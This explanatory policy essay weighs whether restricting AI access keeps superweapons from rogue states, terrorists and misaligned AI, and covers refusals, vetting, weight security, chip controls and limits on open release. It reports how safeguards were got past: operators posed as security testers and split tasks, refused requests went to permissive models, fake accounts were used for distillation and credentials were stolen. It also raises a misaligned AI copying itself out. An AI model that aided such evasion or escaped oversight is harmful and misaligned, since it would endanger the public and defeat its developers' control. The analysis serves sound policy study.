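# Would rogue states, misaligned AI systems and terrorists still acquire superweapons if access to AI were restricted?

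## What exactly is the claim?

Companies and governments limit who may use the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, partly to keep them from people who want weapons of mass destruction. An access restriction is any measure that limits who can use, copy or build an AI system of a given capability. Many such measures are company rules. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single model in two forms. Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser safeguards and goes to organisations that apply for it. In October 2026, OpenAI similarly restricted GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model, to approved organisations. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that this model has the same weights (the parameters that training produces)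 as the company's general model, GPT-6 Astra. The two differ only in what they will answer and who may use them. On a set of questions about biological risk, the general model refused 29.2% and the restricted one 9.4%.

Other restrictions apply earlier, by controlling the specialised chips that AI runs on or by securing the weights. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats chips, weights and safeguards as three means of nonproliferation, the policy of keeping a dangerous capability from spreading to more actors.

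An old objection to arms control also applies to restricting access to AI. The objection is that law-abiding laboratories will apply for access, while a rogue state, a terrorist group or an AI system with goals of its own will acquire superweapons some other way.

### The argument, step by step

1. Powerful AI can help an actor make a superweapon.
2. Several kinds of actor want superweapons, among them rogue states, terrorists and misaligned AI systems.
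3. An access restriction binds only those who obey it or who depend on the supplier that it governs.
4. Restriction alone is therefore not enough to keep superweapons from these actors.

The conclusion does not quite follow, because an actor that ignores the rules still needs the means to acquire a superweapon. A terrorist group, for example, must still find a capable AI model somewhere or manage without one. The argument therefore also needs the premise that at least some of these actors have another route, either AI from a different source or methods that don't need AI.

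There are routes to superweapons both with and without AI. *Catastrophic AI misuse*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, mentions three that use AI. An actor could trick a model out of its safeguards (jailbreaking), steal a model, or use an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run. The profile nonetheless says that rogue states and terrorists are less likely than others to have AI that can create new weapons of mass destruction, because large companies and governments such as those of the United States and China will probably control it. Without AI, governments built nuclear, chemical and biological weapons decades before language models existed.

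The added premise is in tension with the claim that AI helps. Specialists use the word uplift for how much AI raises an actor's chance of success compared with the other tools available. If uplift is large, losing access to AI greatly reduces that chance, so a restriction can make a difference. A restriction achieves little when uplift is small, but then AI was never the main source of the danger. To show that restriction fails, an objector has to show either that AI makes little difference to the weapon in question or that the actor can easily find a substitute for the restricted model. Neither is likely to be equally true of a government, a cult and a misaligned AI system.

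### Two kinds of superweapon

A superweapon is a weapon that can kill on a mass scale, such as an engineered pandemic, or one that lets its owner disable or dominate a state. A system that tracks every enemy submarine would be the second kind, even if it never killed anyone.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the word "superweapon" mainly for weapons that give a state one of two degrees of dominance. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence. It could come from a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, exotic devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, or next-generation drones. A "strategic monopoly" would go further and remove the other side's ability to retaliate. It could come from a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can no longer hide, the ability to locate mobile nuclear launchers,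 deception on a scale that blinds an opponent's commanders, or a missile defence that stops a return strike. They also include weapons that nobody has yet thought of. The list is speculative and is worded with "might" and "could".

Most of these would be useless to a terrorist. Finding an enemy's submarines helps only a government that has a rival to coerce and forces that can exploit the discovery. An engineered pathogen suits terrorists better than states. It may spread back to the side that released it (blowback), which makes it a poor weapon for a government that wants to rule the people it attacks, but a group that wants mass death for its own sake may not care. Hendrycks and colleagues accordingly discuss bioweapons under terrorism. They discuss attacks on infrastructure under both state threats and terrorism, since such an attack could help a state win a war or a terrorist cause chaos.

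How much AI can help also depends on the kind of weapon. The essay *AI and Cheap Weapons* points out that the main obstacle to biological and cyber weapons is expertise, which AI can supply, whereas a nuclear programme still needs enrichment and heavy industry, no matter how good the advice.

### What current models can do

OpenAI rates its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, as Critical in cybersecurity, the top level of its scale, and High, one level lower, in biology and chemistry, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains in plain language that a Critical model, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with nobody guiding each step. In biology, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 says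 the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel one. Anthropic also placed the successor, Mythos 5.2, below the novel-weapon threshold in November, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* by the commentator thezvi.

These are the companies' judgements of their own products, but outsiders have tested some of the same models. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts with its cyber safeguards switched off, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*. The network was smaller than a real one and had no security team watching it. Infobae also describes a separate evaluation by the firm Irregular, in which no model managed to attack a fully protected target.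 On biology, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the model as highly capable but reports mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump.

The claim that AI can help is well supported for cyberattacks and fairly well supported for known biological weapons. For novel pathogens, it is still a forecast. Most weapons of dominance have no rating at all. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but has no category for missile defence or submarine tracking.

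### The three actors

A rogue state is a government that breaks international weapons rules and is hard to restrain through ordinary diplomacy. The label is contested because governments tend to apply it to their enemies. It fits small pariah states better than great powers such as China or the United States, which develop their own frontier models (the most capable of their time), so no supplier's rule could cut them off.

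This dispute requires a broad definition of "terrorist" as any non-state group or individual who seeks to kill or disrupt on a large scale, including a lone attacker with no political programme.

A misaligned AI is a system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Access rules limit which people may use AI, so they fit rogue states and terrorists better than a misaligned AI, which is the system being used.

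Hendrycks and colleagues put terrorist groups and small pariah states together as "rogue actors". That category may be good enough for a policy on chip exports, but it is too coarse for judging whether restriction fails. A government has its own territory, budget and laboratories, and a capital city that others can threaten. A terrorist group usually has none of these.

*AI and Cheap Weapons* suggests why each of the three actors might want a superweapon, using the example of mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms with reversed molecular structures that could escape natural immune defences. A rogue government might want them as a last-resort deterrent, a doomsday cult might intend to release them from the start, and a misaligned AI would be immune to the disease. This shows that a motive is conceivable, not that anyone has it. Somewhat firmer evidence comes from ABC News' *Anthropic says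 it blocked misuse of AI* (2026), which reports the company's statement that it had stopped bad actors from using its models for, among other things, research that could have led to biological weapons. However, this is Anthropic's own account, and research that "could have led" to weapons may not have been intended to produce them.

### Three meanings of "still acquire"

Someone who says that these actors will get their weapons anyway may mean any of three things:

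- eventually: the actor will have the weapon one day, whatever the restriction;
- just as soon: the actor will have it by the same date as without the restriction;
- with the same probability: over a given period, the restriction does not lower the chance that the actor gets it.

A calculation shows how much these differ. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that some terrorist group acquires a mass-casualty weapon, and that a restriction cuts this to 1%. These figures are invented; nobody knows the real ones. If the annual chance is *p*, the chance of at least one acquisition in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

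| Period | Without restriction (5% a year) | With restriction (1% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 40.1% | 9.6% |
| 50 years | 92.3% | 39.5% |
| 100 years | 99.4% | 63.4% |

If the claim is read as saying that these actors would eventually acquire superweapons, the restriction fails. A chance of about 40% over fifty years is too high to count as safe, and any constant yearly chance above zero approaches certainty given enough time. This reading is easy to defend but nearly useless for policy, because it is equally true of a restriction that cuts the risk to a fifth and of one that does nothing. It is closely related to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that at some level of technology devastation becomes the default outcome.

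The same restriction succeeds on the other two readings. It lowers the chance of an acquisition within ten years from about 40% to about 10%, and moves the year when an acquisition becomes more likely than not from the 14th to the 69th.

A measure can also affect when groups acquire a superweapon without affecting how many eventually do, or the reverse. If it delays every group by three years but stops none of them, the same number will eventually acquire the weapon, unless police catch some of the groups, or the groups fall apart, during the delay. A measure that stops four groups out of five may not delay the fifth at all. Fewer terrorists would then have the weapon, but terrorists as a class would acquire it as early as before.

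The table's figures depend on the lower rate lasting, which is a generous assumption. If the restriction works for five years and falling costs then bring back the 5% rate, the ten-year chance is about 26% and the fifty-year chance is about 91%, barely lower than with no restriction.

### Insufficient, or useless?

Many supporters of restriction accept the numbered argument's conclusion that restriction is insufficient. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the research organisation RAND warns that no single safeguard can stop an actor from trying to develop weapons with AI, and it recommends combining access restriction with screening of precursors, detection of misuse, and deterrence and response. Hendrycks and colleagues, who want strict controls on chips, also think that keeping AI from terrorists will take several lines of defence.

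To count against having restrictions at all, the objection needs the stronger claim that they reduce the danger too little to justify their drawbacks. One example of an actor who got round a rule does not settle how much restrictions reduce the danger. A different case against restriction holds that it matters little if rogue actors obtain powerful AI, because the technology favours defenders. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute this view to advocates of a hands-off policy and reject it. Someone who holds it could believe that restrictions work perfectly and still oppose them.

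An actor that acquires a superweapon may also never use it. An actor's overall chance of using a superweapon is the chance that it acquires one multiplied by the chance that it then uses it. Access restrictions affect the first chance, while deterrence, norms and fear of blowback mostly affect the second. 80,000 Hours notes that nobody has launched a nuclear strike since Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and attributes this partly to international norms. In another invented example, a government has a 20% chance of acquiring a weapon and a 5% chance of using it if it does, while a terrorist group has a 2% chance of acquiring one and a 50% chance of using it if it does. Each has a 1% overall chance of use, but an access restriction that halved both actors' chances of acquisition would reduce the government's by ten percentage points and the terrorist group's by one.

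Weapons of mass killing do most of their harm when they are used or accidentally released, but weapons of dominance can do damage earlier. A government that can neutralise a rival's missiles may get its way by letting the rival know. Even a mistaken belief can be dangerous. A Stockholm International Peace Research Institute report cited by 80,000 Hours found that a state's belief that its opponents have new nuclear capabilities can be enough to upset deterrence, even if nothing has been deployed.

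## Whom does each kind of restriction stop?

Supporters of restriction do not expect terrorists or pariah states to follow rules. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that great powers can restrain one another with threats because each has a lot to lose. They think threats may fail against rogue actors, who are less predictable, so governments should instead limit what these actors can do. They take nuclear policy as a model because it keeps enriched uranium and plutonium out of terrorists' reach.

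They propose three levers:

- compute security: knowing where advanced AI chips are and stopping smugglers from moving them;
- information security: protecting model weights and research ideas from theft and leaks;
- AI security: building safeguards into AI systems so that they are reliable and do not help attackers.

Each kind of restriction has a counterpart in weapons control. Governments coordinate nuclear exports through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and exports of chemical precursors and biological agents through the Australia Group. They keep weapon designs secret, and companies that make DNA to order screen the orders they receive. Hendrycks and colleagues credit export controls with helping to make catastrophes from weapons of mass destruction rare. They think chips are also suited to export controls because chips are physical objects that few companies can make, and because the computing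 power used to train a model correlates at over 95% with its performance on standard tests. Unlike uranium, a chip could also be designed to check its own location and shut down if someone moves it across a border.

The analogy between chips and fissile material is imperfect, because every nuclear bomb needs its own fissile material, whereas an AI developer needs a vast number of chips only for training. Anyone who has the finished weights can copy them for almost nothing and run them on far fewer chips. Chip controls therefore matter most against an actor that wants to train its own frontier model. Guarding the weights matters more than controlling chips against an actor that would be content with a copy of someone else's model.

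### Refusals and filters

Most users reach a frontier model through its developer's servers, so the developer can decide what the model will answer. Refusal training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. Separate programs called classifiers block requests and answers that look dangerous. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, some systems withstood tens of thousands of attempts to get past the safeguards before anyone succeeded.

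These measures affect everyone who depends on the service, and probably terrorists most, since few of them could build their own model. They are less useful against a misaligned AI. A model learns to refuse during training, so refusals are no protection if the training has gone wrong. A separate classifier might still block what the model produces.

People usually get round these restrictions by hiding the purpose of their work. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and describes as sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used the company's model, Claude, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful. The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms testing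 their clients' defences, and they divided the operation into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Claude carried out 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

China is not a rogue state in the sense used here, but a pariah government could tell the same lies. The safeguards did not prevent the campaign, but they eventually detected the sustained activity, and Anthropic banned the accounts over the following ten days. Most of the group's other tools were open-source, so Claude was the main component that a supplier could take away.

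Banning a user's account does not undo the help a model has already given. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a cell in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, including a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometres. Safeguards blocked many but not all of the cell's requests. A test of one rocket appears to have failed. Anthropic banned the cell's accounts, but by then the cell had built simulation software that works offline, without Claude.

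If one company refuses a user, the user can also try another. In May 2026, Anthropic investigated a platform that resold access to AI models to life scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service. Some customers were virologists with links to military institutions. The platform's developers had set it up to send a competitor's more permissive model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

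In another case, a researcher planning experiments on bird flu could get help only from Anthropic's weakest models, because the classifiers on the stronger ones blocked the work. Anthropic estimates that the help was limited and mostly clerical. It does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. Its account suggests that filters can make the help worse even when they can't block it completely. How much worse the help gets depends on the best model the user can find elsewhere, including open-weight models, which lag behind the most advanced models.

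Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but nobody knows how many offenders it missed.

### Vetted access

Unlike a filter, which screens requests, a vetting scheme screens the people and organisations making them. Hendrycks and colleagues compare such schemes to the checks that laboratories must already pass before handling dangerous biological materials. A virologist could prove her identity and receive help that the public cannot get, and the AI company could withdraw that help if she abused it. Anthropic offers its Mythos models on this principle. OpenAI has also limited the cybersecurity help that its Astra models give.

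Companies have started vetting users partly because filters can't distinguish harmful intentions from harmless ones. Anthropic found two researchers using Claude to study or redesign toxins, work that could lead to new painkillers or new poisons. Its classifier let most of this work through because the company had designed it to stop novices from making known weapons. A stricter classifier would also have blocked research into medicines. Anthropic concluded that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities.

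The early record is encouraging. Only one case of the misuse that Anthropic described for December 2025 to August 2026 involved its Fable or Mythos models, and that was illicit copying. But the company can report only what it detects, and some attackers may have got all they needed from the ordinary models.

Vetting should work well against a terrorist who has no scientific job. He would have to impersonate a customer, recruit an insider or steal someone's credentials. Criminals have already stolen credentials for ordinary accounts. One group hacked a company, stole a key that gives software access to an AI model, and used it for about three weeks. A key stolen from a vetted customer could be worth much more.

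A rogue state has easier options, because its scientists can hold posts at legitimate institutes and may not know what their work is for. According to Anthropic, the Soviet biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science. An AI company can refuse customers from whole countries, which forces a government to work through resellers or front organisations. Anthropic's cases show that state-linked researchers routinely overcome this obstacle to use ordinary models.

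### Stolen weights and copied models

Refusals, filters and vetting all fail if someone steals the weights, because the thief can run the model privately and remove its safeguards. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) summarises a July 2025 meeting of about fifty experts from government, industry and academia. Participants thought security at the leading companies lagged behind the value of the weights, and that many laboratories protected them more as a university or start-up would than as a holder of national secrets would. Some also worried that a company might learn of a break-in late, or only when an outsider reported it.

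Hendrycks and colleagues, who advocate better security, want companies to be able to withstand well-resourced terrorist groups and employees who might leak model weights on principle. They think it implausible to keep out the most capable states, since that would take years and drive away many of the foreign researchers American companies depend on. A small pariah state with skilled hackers would be harder to stop than a terrorist group but easier than the most capable states. The same security measures would hinder a misaligned AI that tried to copy itself to outside computers.

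Governments could add legal controls, but the United States has recently removed one. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a November 2026 rule ended an export control on the weights of the most advanced models. The control was part of a set of January 2025 regulations that the government had never enforced.

A rival can also obtain much of a model's ability without access to its weights. In distillation, developers put large numbers of questions to a strong model and train a weaker one on the answers. Many companies do this legitimately with their own models. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese laboratories of doing it covertly with Claude, through fake accounts and stolen credentials. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators affiliated with Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from over 3,500 fraudulent accounts.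 When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, the traffic moved to another. Anthropic attributes more than 23 million exchanges in the same months to Moonshot AI. It says Moonshot also passed its customers' questions to Claude and presented the answers as the work of Moonshot's own model.

These are a company's accusations against its competitors, but the US government has made similar claims. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) mentions a US intelligence advisory that named six Chinese firms, and notes that Beijing rejected it.

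Distillation matters for weapons because the teacher's safeguards do not carry over to the student. Anthropic's experiments also suggest that a student can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities from exchanges that hardly mention those subjects. A terrorist group is unlikely to distil a model itself, since it would need chips, engineers and a decent model to start from. But if a laboratory distils a frontier model and publishes the student's weights, terrorists can download them. A rogue state could download them too, or train its own student.

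### Chip export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has extended the controls several times. The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. They also need a licence to supply any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in countries under a US arms embargo.

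The rule targets two ways around the earlier controls: smuggling the chips into China and renting computing power in data centres elsewhere (News, *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb Chinas access*, 2026).

Prosecutors have alleged smuggling on a large scale. In March 2026, they charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, one of them a senior vice president. The men allegedly directed a company in Southeast Asia to order $2.5 billion worth of servers, of which at least $510 million worth allegedly went to China, and set up dummy equipment to satisfy auditors, according to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026). In August, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over a scheme involving 130 servers and called a manager at the chipmaker Nvidia its central figure, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged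 with smuggling chips to China* (2026). A Californian businessman later faced charges for allegedly sending more than $300 million worth of servers through Malaysia and Singapore, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts five such American prosecutions.

Smuggling is probably not the main way that China gets these chips, however. In one purchase in the Californian case, 27 servers cost about $7.6 million. At that price, and with the usual eight chips per server, the $2.5 billion Super Micro order would contain about 71,000 chips. The US government approved the sale of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to congressional figures relayed in HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five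 Nations*. Approvals may exceed deliveries, and the chip models differ. But because the government chose to relax this control, China's access to the chips is weak evidence about whether controls can work.

China is also a poor guide to what a pariah state or a terrorist group could manage. It has a huge technology industry, legitimate trade that can hide shipments, and companies willing to pay billions. A small, isolated state would struggle to gather enough chips to train a frontier model, even with smugglers' help.

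Running an existing model is much easier. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the new rule's threshold for rented computing power at the equivalent of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. On the same assumptions as before, that many chips would cost a buyer around $26 million. The rule covers companies based in China, Iran and North Korea, but a data centre that rents out less than the threshold does not trigger it. Other sanctions may still forbid the deal. The rule classifies customers by where their parent company is based, so a terrorist's front company in a country without an embargo might escape it.

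Chips that report their own location would make smuggling harder, but they are not ready. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rate their readiness as low, the grade they give measures that lack working prototypes or a full definition. They give their highest readiness grade to tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors.

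### Limits on open release

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses control of the model, because nobody can recall the copies and users can remove the safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want an international agreement against releasing the weights of any model with the skill of an expert virologist. They think releasing such a model publicly may be far more dangerous than letting a rival superpower steal it, because terrorists are much more likely than superpowers to make biological weapons.

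Restricting the release of models above an agreed limit mainly affects actors that can neither train a frontier model nor steal one, which describes most terrorists and some pariah states. It needs no new technology, but it works only if every developer that can build such a model consents. A single release by a company in a country outside the agreement would be enough to supply everyone.

Account bans also can't stop people from using models that run on their own machines. The Next Web describes a surveillance system that a consultant in Mali built with Claude's help to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned his account.

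A company can train a misaligned AI even if the model's release is limited, but the limit keeps the model in fewer places, where the company can still switch it off.

### A halt to development

A halt would stop developers from training more capable models. Barnett and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compare five plans for halting or restricting dangerous AI work. All five require substantial control over computing power, whether by tracking chips, monitoring data centres or limiting chip production. One plan would stop the production of new AI chips worldwide. Only a few dozen advanced factories make these chips, and rival governments could check for themselves that a factory had closed. Barnett and colleagues believe this plan could delay dangerous AI by decades if governments acted soon enough.

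Unlike a vetting scheme, a halt on training stronger models could affect all three actors. If nobody trains a stronger model, terrorists cannot misuse it, rogue states cannot steal it, and it cannot turn out misaligned. But a halt would not affect models that already exist. If those are dangerous, governments would also have to control how people run and modify them, perhaps even on personal computers.

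A determined state could try to evade a halt on AI development by continuing in a hidden data centre. Better algorithms would help it by letting developers achieve the same result with fewer chips. Barnett and colleagues therefore consider measures as intrusive as banning some lines of research and tracking important researchers. They find that most of the plans rely on at least some technology that is still at an early stage of development. The United States and China would also both have to accept the halt or have it forced on them.

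### Do rules bind only the well-intentioned?

The slogan is true of voluntary pledges. A promise not to publish dangerous weights restrains only the developers that make and keep it. Terms of service that forbid weapons research will not stop a user who wants a weapon unless the company also detects and blocks him.

Controls on a scarce input can stop people who have no intention of obeying them. To keep enriched uranium from a terrorist, only the people who guard it have to obey the rule. Chip controls work the same way on a government that cannot make advanced chips, as do a company's filters on a user who has no good substitute for its model.

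Such controls depend on suppliers, some of whom may be corrupt. In the Super Micro and Nvidia cases, people inside the supply chain are accused of breaking the rules. But the alleged schemes needed false paperwork, intermediaries and a great deal of money, and several ended in arrests. Controls that make evasion this difficult and risky constrain it to some extent, even if it sometimes succeeds.

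The slogan becomes truer as the input becomes less scarce. Frontier weights are scarce while one company holds them securely, less scarce once competitors have distilled the model, and not scarce after someone publishes them.

The table gives a rough judgement of how each restriction affects each actor, assuming that suppliers enforce it competently.

| Restriction | Terrorists | Rogue states | Misaligned AI |
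|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and filters | Strong against novices with no substitute model; weaker if they hide their purpose | Moderate; resellers and other models offer ways round | Weak; a separate filter may catch some outputs |
| Vetted access | Strong against outsiders; weak against insiders and stolen credentials | Moderate; real institutes can act as fronts | No direct effect |
| Security of weights | Strong if companies meet the standard that supporters propose | Uncertain; depends on the state's hackers | Hinders escape to outside computers |
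| Chip export controls | Weak; running a model takes few chips | Strong against training a frontier model; weak against running one | Limits where an escaped copy could run |
| Limits on open release | Strong only while every capable developer complies | Moderate; theft and distillation remain possible | Keeps the model where its developer can switch it off |
| Halt to development | Prevents new help; leaves existing models | Prevents new help unless the state has a hidden project | Strong if it comes before a dangerous system exists |

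## How long does a restriction hold?

A restriction that works today may fail in a few years because the ability it guards gets cheaper to reproduce. Researchers find ways to train models with less computing power, and chipmakers sell more computing power per dollar. Training a program to classify the pictures in a standard test with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021 (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*).

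The most advanced models have become more expensive to train because leading companies use far more computing for each new one. According to research that Pilz and colleagues cite, the computing used to train the largest models has doubled about every six months since 2010, while the computing that a dollar buys has doubled only about every two years. If both figures are right, the cost of the computing used to train the largest models has grown almost threefold each year.

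### Access and performance

Pilz and colleagues express a model's performance as *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). Here *i* is the money spent on computing, *f*ₕ converts the money into a number of operations, and *f*ₐ converts the operations into performance. Better chips improve *f*ₕ and better algorithms improve *f*ₐ. Progress in either has two effects:

- the access effect: a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it;
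- the performance effect: a given amount of money buys better performance.

Suppose training AI models becomes three times as efficient in a year. A model that cost $1 billion to train last year now costs about $333 million, so more companies can afford to train one like it. But a leading company that still has $1 billion to spend can now train a model that would have cost $3 billion last year, so it can stay ahead of them.

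Pilz and colleagues therefore expect dangerous abilities to appear first in the biggest spenders' models and then spread. The leader's advantage shrinks if performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so spending more no longer gives a useful lead.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes policies that target the frontier, wherever it is at the time, from policies that target a fixed capability, such as helping a novice to hack a power grid. A government can follow the frontier by watching the few companies that can afford to train the largest models, but to keep a fixed capability from terrorists it has to watch more people every year. Toner thinks that restricting AI help with biological weapons and with attacks on infrastructure means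 restricting a fixed capability.

Toner imagines what would happen to nuclear controls if a bomb needed less uranium, and less enrichment, each year. At first, inspectors could watch the large stocks and the enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains a little uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective. Nuclear technology has not developed like this, but Toner thinks AI has. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

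Weapons of mass killing mostly fit her fixed-capability case. A pathogen that could kill millions stays dangerous however good later models become, unless vaccines and other defences also improve. Weapons of dominance are closer to the frontier case, because they have to beat a rival's current defences. A model that could find submarines when it was released might fail five years later against submarines that a newer model had helped to hide. A lead in AI could therefore protect a great power against a rogue state's bid for dominance for longer than it protects anyone against a known pathogen.

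Toner does not extend her argument to misaligned AI. Societies have often adapted when dangerous people gained new tools, but they have no experience with machines more capable than themselves.

### How fast does the cost fall?

If a capability costs *C* to train at first, and efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, then:

cost after *t* years = *C* / *g*ᵗ

The time until the cost falls to a budget *B* is ln(*C*/*B*) / ln *g*. The table shows this time for capabilities that initially cost $1 billion and $10 billion.

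| Yearly gain in efficiency (*g*) | From $1 billion to $1 million | From $10 billion to $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.3 years | 8.4 years |
| 6 | 3.9 years | 5.1 years |
| 16 | 2.5 years | 3.3 years |

The three rates cover the range of estimates that the research organisation Epoch AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had published by December 2025. The highest rate is more than five times the lowest, so these dates are too uncertain to use as forecasts.

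Older evidence mostly supports the low end. The cost of image classification fell from $1,000 to $5 in four years, a factor of about 3.8 a year. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a factor of about 3.2 a year. But progress has sometimes been slower. Between 2012 and 2019, better algorithms cut the computing needed to match AlexNet, an early image classifier, by 97.7%, a factor of only 1.7 a year, although this leaves out the falling price of chips.

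The rate of progress is uncertain partly because it depends on whether we measure discovery or catching up. A follower can copy published methods and distil stronger models, so the resources needed to catch up probably fall faster than those needed for discovery. It is also unclear how well progress on standard tests reflects progress on the skills that matter for weapons. Progress could also slow as researchers use up the easier improvements.

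The formula covers only the cost of computing power. Training a large model is also a difficult engineering task, as Pilz and colleagues point out, and computing power does not guarantee a good result. A terrorist group with $1 million would still need people with the skills to train a model.

The yearly rate at which the cost of a capability falls matters more than its starting cost. At *g* = 6, a starting cost ten times as high takes only 1.3 years longer to fall to $1 million. Halving the rate from 6 to 3 adds 2.4 years. If companies kept their best training methods secret, others would have to rediscover them, and the cost would fall more slowly for them. This secrecy could delay the spread of a capability longer than a high starting cost does.

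### What happened to cryptography

Governments have lost control of a powerful technology in this way before. For about thirty years after the Second World War, American and British intelligence agencies had a near-monopoly on advanced cryptography. The computers it required cost millions of dollars, and most of the research was secret. In the late 1970s, academics published encryption methods that the agencies had wanted to keep to themselves, including RSA.

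Personal computers were too slow to run RSA comfortably until the early 1990s, so its publication did not immediately give everyone strong encryption. Then computers became fast enough, and the software spread across borders over the internet. Around 2000, the US government gave up most of its restrictions on exporting strong encryption.

Like encryption software, AI models are expensive to design, almost free to copy and easier to run as hardware improves. Encryption users also needed only a code that met a fixed level of strength, and did not care whether an intelligence agency had a better one.

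The comparison with encryption is less helpful for predicting how long a restriction on AI would hold. AI should be easier to control for two reasons. An encryption method can fit into a few lines of code that any programmer can rewrite, whereas reproducing a frontier model takes a great deal of computing even for someone who knows the method. Leading AI companies also publish much less about their methods than academic cryptographers did. But AI already has a large commercial market, and some companies give their models away, which should make it harder to control.

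The failure of restrictions on AI might also do more harm than the failure of restrictions on encryption did. Encryption mainly protects its users, and online banking depends on it, so most people gained when the restrictions failed. An AI that could help a novice make a biological weapon might help attackers far more than defenders.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

If a company publishes the weights of a model that cost far more than $1 million to train, nobody needs to wait for the cost of training to fall to $1 million. A terrorist group would probably download a model rather than train one, so the important delay is how long it takes for a capability of closed models to appear in an open-weight one.

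That delay is a few months. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models released since January were on average four months behind the best closed models on its index of general ability. The gap was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch's estimate in October 2025 was about three months.

A more recent analysis by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), found a similar lag. For each major open-weight model, it identified the first public closed model to have equalled its score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and a closed model had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several flagship open-weight models since 2024 were roughly two to six months behind when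 their weights came out.

The lag on cyber tasks seems to be somewhat longer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, estimated it at four to seven months for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks, ranging from non-expert to expert level. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as one from five months earlier.

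AISI also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a model seven months older that was not at the frontier even when it was released. AISI gives these results less weight because it has fewer such simulations and they include no active defenders. For most of 2025, it had measured a lag of six to ten months.

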